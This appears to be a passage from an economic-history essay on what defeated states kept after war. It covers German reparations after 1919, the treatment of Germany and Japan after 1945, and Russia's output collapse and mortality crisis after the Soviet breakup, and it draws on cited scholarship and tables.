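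The timing fits this explanation, and so does the fact that the class with the most eligible children gained the most. But imports resumed in the same period, and Cox did not compare children who received the meals with similar children who didn't. *Emotional Deprivation in Children* also describes studies from the time in which German children from underprivileged families stayed small even after they had enough to eat, while other children caught up quickly. Both findings could be true, since the working-class average could rise even if the poorest children did not recover. The averages also exclude children who died.

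The winners first withheld food to pressure Germany, then helped repair the damage, partly through private charity. A defeated population's welfare can change greatly within two years, depending on what the winners still want from its government.

### Ruinous or bearable?

The economist John Maynard Keynes resigned from the British delegation at the peace conference and attacked the treaty in *The Economic Consequences of the Peace* (1919). He predicted that any attempt to collect the bill would lead to depression, hunger, political chaos and a return to militarism. He thought Germany could pay at most 40 billion gold marks. The winners came to expect 50 billion, which is not much more, so his warning applies most strongly to the much larger sums discussed in 1919.

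Keynes later argued that Germany might be unable to transfer reparations abroad even if it could raise the money at home. A government can tax its people in marks, but foreign creditors want foreign currency, which a country has to earn by exporting more than it imports. To export more, it has to lower its prices and therefore its wages. If Germany cut its export prices by 10 per cent and foreigners bought only 5 per cent more, it would earn about 5.5 per cent less and have less foreign currency to pay reparations.

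The French economist Étienne Mantoux wrote the best-known reply to Keynes, published after Mantoux died in 1945. Arsenal for Democracy's *AFD Ep 368 Links and Notes* (2021) quotes his verdict that Keynes "had been wrong on various counts". One of his main arguments was that Germany under Hitler spent far more each year on rearmament than Keynes had thought it could pay in reparations.

Marks and Schuker conclude that Germany could have paid much more but chose not to. Marks points out that inflation had started before reparations and was lowest in the late 1920s, when payments were highest. German government records show that leaders in 1922 and 1923 put off reforming taxes and stabilizing the currency in the hope of reducing the reparations bill. In 1924 the British expert Josiah Stamp estimated that taxing Germans as heavily as the winners taxed their own citizens would yield more than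 4 billion marks a year for reparations. Schuker adds that Chancellor Heinrich Brüning pleaded poverty abroad in 1932 while planning to triple the secret armaments budget.

This evidence is strong on Germany's unwillingness to pay but weaker on what would have happened if it had tried. Stamp himself thought Germany could raise far more in taxes than it could transfer abroad. Because Germany paid with borrowed money, nobody found out whether it could earn the foreign currency through exports. An elected German government that raised taxes and cut wages for 37 years to pay former enemies would also have struggled to stay in office.

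Writers also often compare Germany's debt with Britain's. If Marks is right that the A bonds already excluded Germany's early payments, Germany owed about 185 per cent of national output, against 165 per cent for Britain. Stuttaford (2024), in *German Reparations*, puts the German figure at 160 per cent, after following the historian Niall Ferguson in subtracting 7 billion marks for those payments from the 50 billion. Britain also owed most of its debt to its own citizens, so the interest stayed in the country, while reparations went abroad.

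Income data suggest that Germany recovered from the war, but with difficulty. By Angus Maddison's historical estimates, German income per person was about 11 per cent higher in 1929 than in 1913. Over the same period it rose by about as much in Britain and by about a third in France, both of which had won the war. If German income per person had kept growing at its pre-war rate of about 1.6 per cent a year, it would have been 29 per cent above its 1913 level by 1929. The shortfall amounts to about nine years of growth, but much of it was due to the war itself. By 1932 the Depression had pushed income below its 1913 level again. Much of the rebound that Organski and Kugler called the phoenix factor therefore took place under Hitler, with the help of rearmament.

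France had paid in full for two lost wars in the previous century. *Napoleonic Wars Reparations* (Hinrichsen, 2023) puts the bill after Napoleon's defeat in 1815 at just under 2 billion francs over five years. The economist Clifford Thies estimates that the 5-billion-franc indemnity after the Franco-Prussian War of 1870–71 cost France about the same share of its output, and that the nominal German bill of 1921 was about eight times as heavy. The table uses Thies's ratio to calculate the last two rows.

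| Indemnity | Share of one year's national output |
|---|---|
| France, 1815 | About a quarter |
| France, 1871 | About a quarter |
| Germany, full bill of 1921 | About twice |
| Germany, A and B bonds | About three-quarters |
| Germany, amount paid by 1931 | About three-tenths |

Germany ended up paying a slightly larger share of a year's output than France did, but over 12 years and largely with other people's money. The winners seriously asked for about three times the French burden. These ratios are rough because nobody can measure German output well during the inflation. Stuttaford's figures imply an economy less than half the size that Thies's imply.

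*Making the French Pay* (White, 1999) finds that France lost a great deal of output, consumption and capital because of the reparations after 1815. White argues that France paid because doing so allowed it to rejoin the great powers as an equal. Foreign troops also occupied part of France after its defeats in 1815 and 1871, and left once it had paid or arranged to pay. Germany had the opposite incentive, since it recovered the Rhineland early by agreeing to pay less than before.

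### Germany's allies

Austria-Hungary, an empire of about 50 million people, disappeared. The winners' treaties confirmed the break-up, but Czechs, Poles, South Slavs and others had already declared independence or joined neighbouring states as the army collapsed. Broadberry and Harrison trace the collapse largely to hunger. Peasants had little reason to sell food when industry made only weapons, so cities starved while there was still food in the countryside. Many Czechs and Poles gained a state of their own from the defeat, but someone counting only the fate of governments would record their independence as a loss.

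The new Austria was so poor that it paid no reparations beyond credits for property it had already handed over. The winners also forbade it to unite with Germany. Hungary fared worse under the Treaty of Trianon in 1920, losing about two-thirds of its territory and more than half its population. About 3 million Hungarian speakers became minorities in neighbouring countries. Hungary was too weak to change these terms alone, but with German and Italian backing it regained some of the land between 1938 and 1941. It lost that land again after the Second World War. In 1923 the winners cut Bulgaria's reparations from 2.25 billion gold francs to 550 million.

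The Ottoman government signed the harshest of the treaties at Sèvres in 1920. It removed the Arab provinces, put the area around Smyrna (now İzmir) under Greek administration, created an Armenian state in the east and placed Ottoman finances under Allied control. Turkish nationalists under Mustafa Kemal rejected the treaty. By the autumn of 1922 they had driven the Greek army out of Anatolia, and none of the major Allies was willing to fight a new war to save the treaty. A second treaty, signed at Lausanne in 1923, recognised Turkey within roughly its present borders and cancelled its reparations. Turkey also ended the legal privileges of foreigners and, as Schuker notes, offered holders of Ottoman bonds only token compensation.

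Turkey regained more autonomy than any other defeated state, but the fighting and the population exchange that followed drove more than a million Orthodox Christians out of Turkey and several hundred thousand Muslims out of Greece. Turkey did not regain the Arab provinces, which Allied troops already held.

### Why the terms did not last

The winners still had the power to hold Germany to the treaty in the early 1920s, but they disagreed about whether to use it. British leaders thought their economy needed Germany to recover, and the United States never ratified the treaty. France wanted to enforce it but was weaker than Germany in the long run. In 1929 France gave up its demand for permanent inspections of the Rhineland to secure the Young Plan. When German troops marched back into the Rhineland in 1936, neither France nor Britain responded with force. Marks concludes that the war and the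 peace settlement had left Germany stronger relative to its neighbours, partly because the winners paid for the damage themselves.

The terms that required Germany's continued cooperation, such as payments and disarmament, lapsed first. The winners had to apply pressure again each time Germany failed to comply, and each crisis cost them money and weakened their unity. Transfers of land lasted longer because the countries that gained the land had their own reasons to defend it and armies to do so. Poland and France kept their gains until Germany was strong enough to invade.

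Germany could wait because the victors' military advantage shrank as it recovered. If a winner's lead kept growing instead, its terms would become easier to enforce every year.

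## What did Germany and Japan keep after 1945?

The Allies demanded unconditional surrender from Germany and Japan in the Second World War, then occupied both countries and took control of their governments. By 1973, West Germans and Japanese earned about as much as the British, who had won. This is the best-known evidence that people can live well after losing to a much stronger enemy. But millions had died, East Germans fared much worse, and neither country regained full military independence.

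### The cost of defeat

By Broadberry and Harrison's figures, the war killed about 6.5 million Germans and 2.4 million Japanese, roughly 9 and 3 per cent of their pre-war populations. It also destroyed 17 per cent of Germany's industrial capital and 34 per cent of Japan's. Most of the deaths came before the surrender, many of them in the last year of fighting, so they resulted more from fighting a total war to the end than from living under the winners.

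The winners also caused much further suffering. Soviet soldiers raped German women in 1945, and historians' estimates range from several hundred thousand victims to about two million. American, British and French soldiers also committed rapes in Germany, as did Americans on Okinawa, though the numbers are smaller and disputed.

At the Potsdam conference in the summer of 1945, the Allies approved the transfer of Germans out of Poland, Czechoslovakia and Hungary, provided that it was "orderly and humane", though it was usually neither. Between 1944 and 1950, about 12 million ethnic Germans fled or were expelled from eastern Europe. At least half a million of them died, and some estimates are several times higher.

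Several winners kept prisoners of war as labourers for years. The Soviet Union captured about 3 million Germans and released the last only in 1956. Soviet records show about 360,000 deaths in the camps, but the historian Rüdiger Overmans thinks the true number may have been about a million. The Soviet Union also sent about 600,000 Japanese to camps, where about 60,000 died. France and Britain put hundreds of thousands of Germans to work in mines and on farms, and sent most home by the end of 1948.

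Civilians in both countries went hungry for about three years. In the spring of 1946, the official ration in the British zone of Germany fell to little more than 1,000 calories a day, about half of what an adult needs. Rations in Japanese cities were about as small and often arrived late, so people traded clothes and furniture for food on the black market. American grain prevented a much larger famine.

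Germany lost about a quarter of the land it had held in 1937, most of it to Poland. Japan gave up Korea, Taiwan, southern Sakhalin and its Pacific islands, together more than two-fifths of its formal empire. *United States Initial Post-Defeat Policy Relating to Japan*, reproduced by the National Diet Library, lists the loss of overseas territory as the first objective for Japan.

Both countries also lost self-government for a time. In June 1945 the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain and France assumed supreme authority over Germany, which had no national government until 1949. Japan kept its emperor, parliament and ministries, but they had to carry out orders from the American general Douglas MacArthur. In February 1946, MacArthur's staff drafted a new Japanese constitution in about a week.

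### From the Morgenthau Plan to the Marshall Plan

Early American plans for Germany were much harsher than later ones. In September 1944 the US Treasury Secretary, Henry Morgenthau, proposed to divide the country and strip the Ruhr of its industry. Roosevelt and Churchill initialled a version that would have made Germany "primarily agricultural and pastoral in its character". Newspapers published the plan within days, and Roosevelt backed away from it after heavy criticism.

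Some of its spirit survived in directive JCS 1067, which the American commander in Germany received in April 1945. The *Directive to the Commander in Chief of the U.S. Occupation Forces* (1945), reproduced by German History in Documents and Images, required him to treat Germany "as a defeated enemy nation" and to do nothing towards its economic rehabilitation except what the occupation's aims required. He could import enough to prevent starvation, or disease and unrest that might endanger his troops, but was not to support a higher standard of living than that of any neighbouring Allied country. Germans needed his permission for any political activity.

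Even this directive limited what the winner could do. It ruled out oppression as an aim, let workers organise, and provided for an eventual return to democracy. But the planned economic restrictions were severe. In March 1946 the four occupying powers agreed to hold German industry to roughly half its 1938 level.

That plan was expensive for the winners. Without exports, Germans could not pay for food, so American and British taxpayers had to. Britain had avoided rationing bread throughout the war but began in July 1946, partly because it was sending grain to its German zone. Germany's neighbours also needed its coal. *Understanding West German Economic Growth in the 1950s* (Eichengreen and Ritschl, 2008) notes that ships carried coal across the Atlantic in 1946 and 1947 because the Ruhr was producing too little. Herbert Hoover, who had organised food relief after the First World War, reported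 to President Truman in March 1947 that Germany could not become a pastoral country without killing or removing 25 million people.

Fear of the Soviet Union pushed policy in the same direction. In the spring of 1947, US Secretary of State George Marshall went to Moscow to negotiate over Germany, without success. According to The Foreign Service Journal (2004), he concluded that the Soviets were doing everything they could "to achieve a complete breakdown in Europe". The day after he returned, he told the diplomat George Kennan to set up a planning staff and recommend a response within two weeks. Marshall publicly offered aid to Europe on 5 June. In July, a new directive replaced JCS 1067 on the grounds that a prosperous Europe needed a productive Germany.

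The Marshall Plan gave western Europe about 13 billion dollars over four years from April 1948. West Germany received about 1.4 billion, much less than Britain or France, although it had also received large amounts of emergency food under an earlier programme.

By 1947, saving money and containing the Soviet Union were both reasons to rebuild Germany, so it is hard to tell how much each mattered. The US government's internal papers on Japan make the two motives somewhat easier to separate.

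### Reform and reversal in Japan

MacArthur's first reforms gave women the vote, legalised trade unions, broke up large estates and sold the land to tenants, and barred about 200,000 people from public life for their part in the war. The Americans also planned to split up the *zaibatsu*, the family-owned conglomerates that dominated Japanese industry, and to ship much of Japan's heavy machinery to the countries it had invaded.

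The change in US policy began with concern about spending. In March 1947 the State Department drew up an economic programme for Japan whose first purpose was an early end to American spending. The other two were a viable economy that would encourage a peaceful and democratic Japan, and a Japanese contribution to recovery in the rest of the Far East. *Speech by Kenneth C. Royall, Secretary of the Army* (1948) called the responsibility and cost of occupation one of the most disappointing aspects of the victory over Germany and Japan. It also argued that a stable Japan could deter new totalitarian threats in the region.

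Officials then turned against the reforms themselves. The US State Department (1948) complained in a memorandum that the purge was turning Japanese people into enemies "where they might have been our friends" and depriving the economy and the government of capable staff. Kennan visited Tokyo in March. In April the army requested 180 million dollars for Japan's recovery, including 125.6 million for industrial raw materials (National Advisory Council, *Appropriation request for Economic Rehabilitation of Japan*, 1948).

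The National Security Council passed the new policy, NSC 13/2, on 7 October 1948. President Truman approved it two days later, according to the US State Department's *The Acting Secretary of State to the Executive Secretary* (1948). The National Diet Library's *Shift in Occupation Policy* lists its main points: a non-punitive peace treaty, the rehabilitation of former politicians and businessmen, a stronger police force, a larger naval base at Yokosuka, and long-term American control of Okinawa. Historians call this change the "reverse course". The Foreign Service Journal describes Kennan's part in it as decisive.

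Cost alone could explain why Washington wanted Japan to support itself, but the American bases and the sudden interest in Japanese friendship had much more to do with the Soviet Union and the Communist advance in China. If needing allies does make winners kinder, Japan is a clear example, though the kinder treatment came with conditions that served the United States.

Countries that Japan had invaded had little say in what it kept. The Far Eastern Commission, which represented the wartime Allies, was supposed to set occupation policy, but Ohno's *US Policy on Japanese War Reparations* explains that its procedures ensured it adopted only policies acceptable to the United States. In *Makin to Department of External Affairs*, Australia's ambassador in Washington reported that the Americans were determined to let other Far Eastern countries' objections frustrate their plans as little as possible.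 The United States stopped removing Japanese machinery for reparations in May 1949, when only a small part of the planned amount had left the country. Japan later paid about a billion dollars in goods and services to four Asian countries. China, where about 10 million people had died, received hardly anything. Japan was fortunate that the United States, which had the most control over it, had the least need for its factories.

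### One people under two winners

The eastern and western parts of Germany had similar incomes before the war and surrendered on the same day, but different victors then controlled them. Comparing what happened to each part is close to an experiment in how two victors treat the same defeated people.

| | West Germany | East Germany |
|---|---|---|
| Reparations | Some dismantling of factories, which ended in 1951 | Heavy dismantling until 1948, and deliveries of new goods until 1953 |
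| Help from the winner | Food, Marshall aid and relief from foreign debt | Little before 1953 |
| Economy | Private ownership and regulated markets | State ownership and central planning |
| Government | Elected from 1949 | One-party rule until 1989 |
| Migration | Millions of refugees arrived | About 3 million people left before the Berlin Wall went up in 1961 |

The Soviet Union took whole factories and thousands of kilometres of railway track. It also ran some 200 of the largest East German firms as its own property and shipped their products east. The historian Rainer Karlsch estimated that reparations and occupation costs consumed nearly half of the Soviet zone's output in 1946 and still about an eighth of East Germany's in 1953. Soviet tanks crushed an uprising there in June 1953. Moscow then gave up its remaining claims to reparations, apparently because it now needed a stable East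 Germany.

Dismantling did less lasting damage than these figures suggest. According to Eichengreen and Ritschl's data, East German industrial capital fell from about 43 per cent above its 1936 level in 1944 to about 2 per cent above it in 1946, so the removals had roughly undone the wartime expansion. In the West, industrial capital fell from 36 to 16 per cent above its 1936 level over the same period.

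The later income gap between East and West Germany was much wider than the gap in surviving machinery. Excluding Berlin, output per person in eastern Germany in 1991 was about a third of the western level. That figure exaggerates the long-run difference because eastern industry had just collapsed after reunification. Estimates for the 1980s are often closer to half. Life expectancy in 1990 was also about three years lower in the East.

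No one can say how much of this gap came from Soviet reparations, because East Germany also had a planned economy, little access to western markets or to the Ruhr's coal and steel, and a steady loss of young and skilled workers. Austria offers a rough comparison. The same four powers occupied it, and the Soviet Union extracted oil and goods from its eastern zone for ten years, but Austria kept an elected government and a market economy. It was the only European country that came close to West Germany's growth in the 1950s. This suggests that the system imposed on East Germany did more lasting harm than the reparations, although Austria also received generous Marshall aid and the Soviets occupied only part of it.

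The Soviet Union had also suffered far more than the United States. It had lost about 25 million people and a quarter of its physical wealth, mostly because of Germany. The United States had lost roughly 400,000 people and its factories were intact, so it had far less to recover from Germany. The Soviet Union both confiscated East Germany's machines and imposed central planning, so it made little practical difference to East Germans which of the two had made them poor.

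### How much did aid and debt relief matter?

West German output grew by almost 8 per cent a year in the 1950s, faster than anywhere else in Europe. Eichengreen and Ritschl argue that most of this growth was recovery from a collapse. Between mid-1944 and mid-1945, output in what became West Germany fell by about two-thirds. In 1948 it was still at 64 per cent of its 1938 level, while British output was 13 per cent above its pre-war level.

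Most West German factories survived the war. From mid-1944 the Allies bombed railways, power stations and synthetic fuel plants, which cut the factories off from coal and materials. In 1946 West German coal output was less than half its 1936 level. Once coal and trains were moving again, existing machines and workers could produce far more without much new investment.

Growth accounting supports this explanation. In the standard model, a 1 per cent rise in capital per hour worked raises output per hour by about a third of a per cent. Capital per hour grew by 4.6 per cent a year in the 1950s, which accounts for about 1.5 points of the 6.9 per cent annual growth in output per hour. Workers moving from farms into industry account for at most about another 0.7 points. Eichengreen and Ritschl attribute most of the remaining growth to the recovery of lost efficiency.

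After the war, German output per person returned to the trend set by its growth from 1900 to 1913, which the Great Depression did not affect. In the 1960s, German efficiency grew no faster than Britain's.

Other economists think ordinary reconstruction explains too little of the growth. Carlin, in *West German Growth and Institutions 1945-90*, finds that catch-up and investment cannot fully account for West German growth in the 1950s, although they explain the years from 1960 to 1973 well. The disagreement depends partly on how one measures the collapse. In Eichengreen and Ritschl's comparison of western European countries, Germany grew 1.1 points a year faster than predicted when the collapse is measured by the change in output from 1938 to 1948. Using the fall from 1941 to 1946 instead shrinks the unexplained part to about 0.6 points, and a different way of calculating growth rates brings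 it below 0.3. These choices matter a lot because the comparison covers only 15 countries.

Eichengreen and Ritschl, like Kugler and Arbetman, find little support for Olson's theory that defeat frees an economy from its old interest groups. Most of the people who had run German big business during the war were still running it in the 1950s. The Americans split up Deutsche Bank, but its regional successors kept a joint shadow board and later merged.

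Debt relief came too late to start West Germany's boom. In the London Debt Agreement of 1953, creditors cut the country's pre-war and post-war foreign debts from about 30 billion marks to about 15 billion. They tied repayment to export earnings and agreed to renegotiate if the burden proved too heavy. The agreement also postponed claims for war reparations until a final peace settlement. The United States had already protected Germany from its other creditors by asking countries that took Marshall aid to hold back their claims.

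Galofré-Vilà, Meissner and colleagues (2019), in *The economic consequences of the 1953 London Debt Agreement*, used the German central bank's monthly reports to study the agreement's effects. They found that social spending per person rose substantially relative to other types of public spending after the agreement. Using a synthetic control, they estimated that total public spending would have been lower without debt relief. They also argued that the agreement helped keep inflation stable and build up the dollar reserves Germany needed to make its currency freely convertible.

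Their evidence links debt relief to public spending more firmly than to growth, and they say only that relief "likely contributed" to growth. Output was already growing very fast before 1953. A VoxEU column adds that Germany made its remaining payments with little stress, so the terms may look too generous in hindsight, but creditors in 1953 did not know that the boom would last. The terms also removed the fear of rising demands that Germany had lived with in the 1920s.

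West Germany even ended up with less public debt than Britain. Its debt stayed below 25 per cent of national income until the 1970s, while Britain's started at 175 per cent. The currency reform of 1948 had wiped out the old German government's domestic debts, at the expense of German savers.

Aid and debt relief therefore probably mattered less than the decision to let Germany produce and trade. Germans could have rebuilt much of their economy without American money, but not if the Allies had enforced the limits on industry they set in 1946.

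### Richer than before the war

Maddison's estimates show how much richer both countries had become by 1973. The figures are in 1990 dollars, rounded to the nearest hundred, and the German figure for 1938 covers the whole country.

| Income per person | 1938 | 1950 | 1973 | Annual growth, 1950–73 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| West Germany | 5,100 | 4,300 | 13,200 | 5.0% |
| Japan | 2,400 | 1,900 | 11,000 | 8.0% |
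| United Kingdom | 6,000 | 6,800 | 12,000 | 2.5% |
| United States | 6,100 | 9,600 | 16,600 | 2.4% |

West German income rose from 45 per cent of the American level in 1950 to 79 per cent in 1973, and Japanese income from 20 to 66 per cent. By 1973 West Germany was still slightly further behind the United States than Germany had been in 1938. Japan had moved far ahead of its pre-war position, so reconstruction can explain only the early part of its growth. American military orders during the Korean War gave its industry a strong start. After that, Japanese companies bought foreign technology, invested heavily and sold to a growing world market, including the United States.

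Germany and Japan could catch up because the United States was growing slowly. If American income per person had grown by 10 per cent a year, Japan's would have fallen from 20 per cent of the American level to about 13 per cent by 1973, even with the same growth of 8 per cent a year.

### Limits on independence

Political independence returned more slowly than prosperity, and some of it never returned.

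| | Germany | Japan |
|---|---|---|
| End of occupation | May 1955 in West Germany | April 1952 |
| Powers the winners kept | Rights over Berlin and reunification until 1990–91 | American rule of Okinawa until 1972 |
| Armed forces | None until 1955, then within NATO, with a limit of 370,000 troops agreed in 1990 | Article 9 of the constitution bans war and "war potential" |
| Foreign bases | American bases since 1945, and Soviet or Russian troops in the East until 1994 | American bases since 1945 |
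| Nuclear weapons | Treaty commitments not to have them | A treaty commitment and a national policy not to have them |

Even after 1955, West Germany could not settle its own borders or negotiate reunification alone, because the four occupying powers had reserved those questions for themselves. They signed a treaty with the two German states in September 1990 and suspended their rights when Germany reunited on 3 October. The treaty ended those rights when it took effect in March 1991, almost 46 years after the surrender. In return, Germany permanently gave up its claim to the eastern lands and confirmed that it would not acquire nuclear, biological or chemical weapons.

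Japan's first security treaty with the United States, signed in 1951, allowed American troops to help put down large-scale riots in Japan at the Japanese government's request. It also barred Japan from granting bases to other countries without American consent. A new treaty removed these terms in 1960. Article 9 stayed in force, but Japan built up what it calls Self-Defense Forces from 1954, and later governments stretched the article's meaning rather than amend it.

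Some of these limits were welcome. By 1951 the United States wanted Japan to build a large army, but Prime Minister Shigeru Yoshida resisted, citing the constitution and the weak economy. Low military spending left Japan more money for investment, and American protection made spending so little less risky. West Germany relied on the same protection but still refused to send troops to Vietnam when the United States asked. Both countries chose their own governments and could turn down some American requests, though neither could easily have defended itself without American help.

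East Germany's rulers had far less freedom. They relied on several hundred thousand Soviet soldiers to stay in power. After Soviet leaders decided in 1989 not to use those soldiers, the East German state lasted less than another year.

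## What did Russia and the Soviet bloc keep after the Cold War?

The Soviet Union broke up in December 1991, after more than 40 years of rivalry with the United States. Russia, the largest of its 15 republics, kept its independence, its nuclear weapons and its permanent seat on the United Nations Security Council. It lost the other 14 republics and its control over eastern Europe. By official figures its economy shrank by more than a third in the 1990s, and millions of Russians died early. Poland and the Baltic states had belonged to the losing bloc too, but its defeat freed them, and they later became richer than they had ever been.

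### Did Russia lose?

The Soviet Union collapsed without a foreign invasion. In 1989 its leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, chose not to use force to save the communist governments of eastern Europe. Hardliners tried to overthrow him in August 1991 and failed, and in December the leaders of Russia, Ukraine and Belarus agreed to dissolve the union. The United States hadn't asked for the breakup, and President George H. W. Bush had gone to Kyiv that summer and warned Ukrainians against "suicidal nationalism".

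Bush told Congress in January 1992 that "by the grace of God, America won the Cold War." Many Russians disagree, and so does Jack Matlock, the American ambassador in Moscow from 1987 to 1991. He argues that the two sides negotiated an end to the Cold War that benefited both, and that the Soviet Union collapsed later for internal reasons.

Outside pressure played some part. By one estimate, the Soviet Union spent a quarter of its output on its military, against about 6 per cent in the United States. But nobody can say how long the Soviet system would have lasted without that burden. Russia resembles a defeated power in how much it gave up, but the United States didn't impose most of those losses, so they are weak evidence of what a winner would choose to do to a loser.

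### What Russia kept and gave up

| | Soviet Union in 1989 | Russia ten years later |
|---|---|---|
| Land and people | 15 republics with 287 million people | Three-quarters of the land and about half of the people |
| Government | Communist rule from Moscow | Its own elected government |
| Nuclear weapons | The world's largest arsenal | All the Soviet warheads that remained |
| Security Council | Permanent seat with a veto | The same seat |
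| Allies in eastern Europe | Six governments in the Warsaw Pact | None, and three of the six countries had joined NATO |
| Troops in eastern Europe | More than half a million | None in those six countries |

In *A Normal Country*, Shleifer and Treisman (2005) stress that the Russian army withdrew peacefully from eastern Europe and the former republics. The last troops left Germany, Estonia and Latvia in August 1994. After the Soviet breakup, about 25 million ethnic Russians lived outside Russia.

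Russia kept far more autonomy than Germany or Japan had after 1945. No occupier wrote its constitution or limited its army, and its nuclear weapons ruled out an invasion. Its influence abroad shrank much more than its self-government did. In 1999 NATO bombed Yugoslavia over Kosovo without the Security Council's approval, even though Russia objected and had kept its veto there.

### How far output fell

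Russia's gross domestic product (GDP) fell by 39 per cent between 1991 and 1998, according to official statistics. *Comparing Apples*, a comparison of Russia with other post-socialist countries, gives a similar figure using both World Bank data and Maddison's estimates. The fall was about four times as large as the one Federle and colleagues found in countries where a war of average severity took place.

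Economists disagree about how much of the fall in output was real. Gaddy and Ickes (2001), in *How to Think About the Post-Soviet Output Fall*, describe opinions that range from the largest collapse ever observed in peacetime to a myth. Anders Åslund took the second view in *The Myth of Output Collapse After Communism* (2000). In one of his examples, Soviet factories turned excellent fresh fish into preserves that were often inedible, but statisticians counted the processing as an addition to GDP. He estimates that by 1995 industry in most former communist countries had shed waste of this kind worth 9 to 20 per cent of GDP.

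Soviet managers exaggerated their output to earn bonuses, so the figures for the 1980s were too high. The figures for the 1990s were too low, because statistical offices missed many new private businesses. In *How Large Was the Output Collapse in Russia?*, Gavrilenkov and Koen compared production figures with consumption figures and concluded that GDP had fallen by no more than a third when official data showed a fall of half, and that household welfare had fallen much less.

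Military spending is another reason output and welfare diverged. Suppose a quarter of a country's output is military and the government cuts it by four-fifths. Total output falls by 20 per cent, even if the country still produces as much food and clothing as before. But the people who built the tanks lose their jobs, and shorter queues for shoes don't help them if they have no wages.

Prices rose by about 2,500 per cent in 1992, which wiped out most people's savings, and many employers paid wages months late. The official figures probably exaggerate how much poorer Russians became, but even if they became only a third poorer, that would be a larger fall than Americans suffered in the Great Depression.

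### The deaths of the 1990s

Russia's death records are much more reliable than its output figures. *Autopsy on an Empire* (Brainerd and Cutler, 2005) reports that the life expectancy of Russian men fell from 64.2 years in 1989 to 57.6 in 1994, while women's fell by 3.3 years. Infant mortality fell and the death rate of men aged 35 to 44 rose by 74 per cent, whereas economic crises usually do most harm to babies and old people. Circulatory diseases, including heart disease and strokes, accounted for 42 per cent of the increase in deaths among men, and suicide, murder, accidents and alcohol poisoning accounted for another third. In a household survey from 1995 to 2001, people aged 30 to 55 with only primary schooling died at about eight times the rate of those with higher education.

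*Russian mortality trends for 1991-2001* (Men, Brennan and colleagues, 2003) estimates that about 2.8 million fewer Russians aged 15 to 69 would have died between 1992 and 2001 if death rates had stayed at their 1991 level. More than three-quarters of them were men. If rates had fallen by 3 per cent a year, as they did in the Czech Republic, about 4 million fewer would have died. The 4 million figure covers 1992 to 2001 and excludes Chechnya, where a war began in 1994, but *The effect of rapid privatisation on mortality in mono-industrial towns* (Azarova, Irdam and colleagues, 2017) gives it for 1990 to 1995.

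The lower estimate may still be too high, because death rates in 1991 were unusually low for Russia. Gorbachev's campaign against alcohol, which ran from 1985 to 1988, had cut official sales by up to two-thirds. *The end of the Soviet Union's anti-alcohol campaign* (Bhattacharya, Gathmann and Miller, 2013) shows that Russian death rates rose steadily from 1960 to 1984, dropped sharply during the campaign and stayed below the old trend for the rest of the 1980s. Measured against that rising trend, death rates in the 1990s look less exceptional.

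### Privatisation, alcohol and stress

Russia sold or gave away most of its large state firms within a few years. *Mass privatisation and the post-communist mortality crisis* (Stuckler, King and McKee, 2009) defined mass privatisation as the transfer of at least a quarter of large state enterprises within two years, through vouchers and giveaways to insiders. It found that countries' mass privatisation was associated with a 12.8 per cent rise in the death rate among men aged 15 to 59, after adjusting for changes in income, trade and prices. Male unemployment also rose, which could explain the link. In countries where more than 45 per cent of people belonged to a club, church, union or other social organisation, the link was no longer statistically significant.

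The economists John Earle and Scott Gehlbach could not reproduce a robust link between mass privatisation and higher mortality. In *Did Mass Privatisation Really Increase Post-Communist Mortality?* (2010), they pointed out that the link appeared only in the former Soviet Union and not in central and eastern Europe. The World Bank's *The dubious link between privatization and mortality* summarises three changes they made to the analysis. They recalculated the measure of privatisation, allowed a short delay before privatisation could affect deaths, and controlled for each country's existing mortality trend. Any one change greatly weakened the link, and any two removed or reversed it.

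Azarova and colleagues avoided some of these problems by comparing 20 Russian towns that each depended on a single large employer. In ten towns, the employer had transferred at least 90 per cent of its shares within two years, and in the other ten, less than half. In 1991 the towns had similar populations, health care and death rates. Interviewers asked almost 14,000 residents about their parents, siblings and partners. Between 1992 and 1998, working-age men in the fast-privatised towns died at rates 13 to 21 per cent higher, depending on the method, and there had been no such difference between 1985 and 1991.

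This is better evidence than the comparison of countries, but it depends on what people remembered after 20 years and may not apply to big cities or villages. The gap of 13 to 21 per cent is also much smaller than the rise in Russia as a whole.

Bhattacharya and colleagues think the end of the anti-alcohol campaign explains much of the crisis. Using records from Russia's regions for 1970 to 2000, they found that the campaign had prevented about 400,000 deaths a year. The regions that drank most beforehand had the largest fall in deaths in the late 1980s and the largest rise in the 1990s. They think many heavy drinkers whom the campaign had kept alive died a few years later, while others started drinking again. Controlling for local income, employment and privatisation did not weaken the result. Poland, Hungary and Czechoslovakia had no such campaign, and their death rates followed a very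 different course.

Supporters of the privatisation explanation replied in *Did Alcohol Policy Really Cause the Postsocialist Mortality Crisis?* (Azarova, Scheiring and colleagues, 2021). They reran the analysis with Russia's far eastern regions separated out and found no effect in the other regions, where about 80 per cent of Russians lived. But they chose which regions to separate partly by looking for those with the most influence on the original result, so it is less surprising that the effect disappeared without them. Their stronger evidence comes from Hungary, where death rates among men in their late thirties rose by 45 per cent between 1988 and 1994, although there had been no earlier anti-alcohol campaign for deaths to rebound from.

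Alcohol could have killed people even without the campaign. Its price fell by 58 per cent relative to other goods between December 1990 and December 1994, and consumption rose by more than a quarter between 1992 and 1994. Brainerd and Cutler estimate that extra drinking caused about a quarter of the increase in deaths between 1989 and 2000, and they get similar results from national data and a survey of Russian households.

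Brainerd and Cutler attribute another quarter of the increase in deaths, with less confidence, to stress. Poverty and shortage of food did not predict which people in the survey would die, but fear of a sudden loss of income might have mattered. Russia's minimum wage, which also set the level of many benefits, fell from about a third of the average wage in the late 1980s to less than 6 per cent in 2000. Countries where the minimum wage fell further relative to the average had larger increases in deaths. Brainerd and Cutler could not explain the remaining half. They found little sign that hospitals had become worse at saving lives, and smoking and obesity had hardly changed.

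These explanations overlap. A man who lost his job when his factory changed owners might drink more because he was anxious and because vodka was cheap. If the drinking killed him, each study would attribute his death to a different cause.

### How much of this did the winner cause?

Western economists advised the Russian government on privatisation, and the US government paid for some of the work. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) made its loans conditional on economic reforms. But Russian politicians decided to free prices and hand out vouchers, and factory managers secured terms that suited them. The Soviet and Russian governments set alcohol policy on their own.

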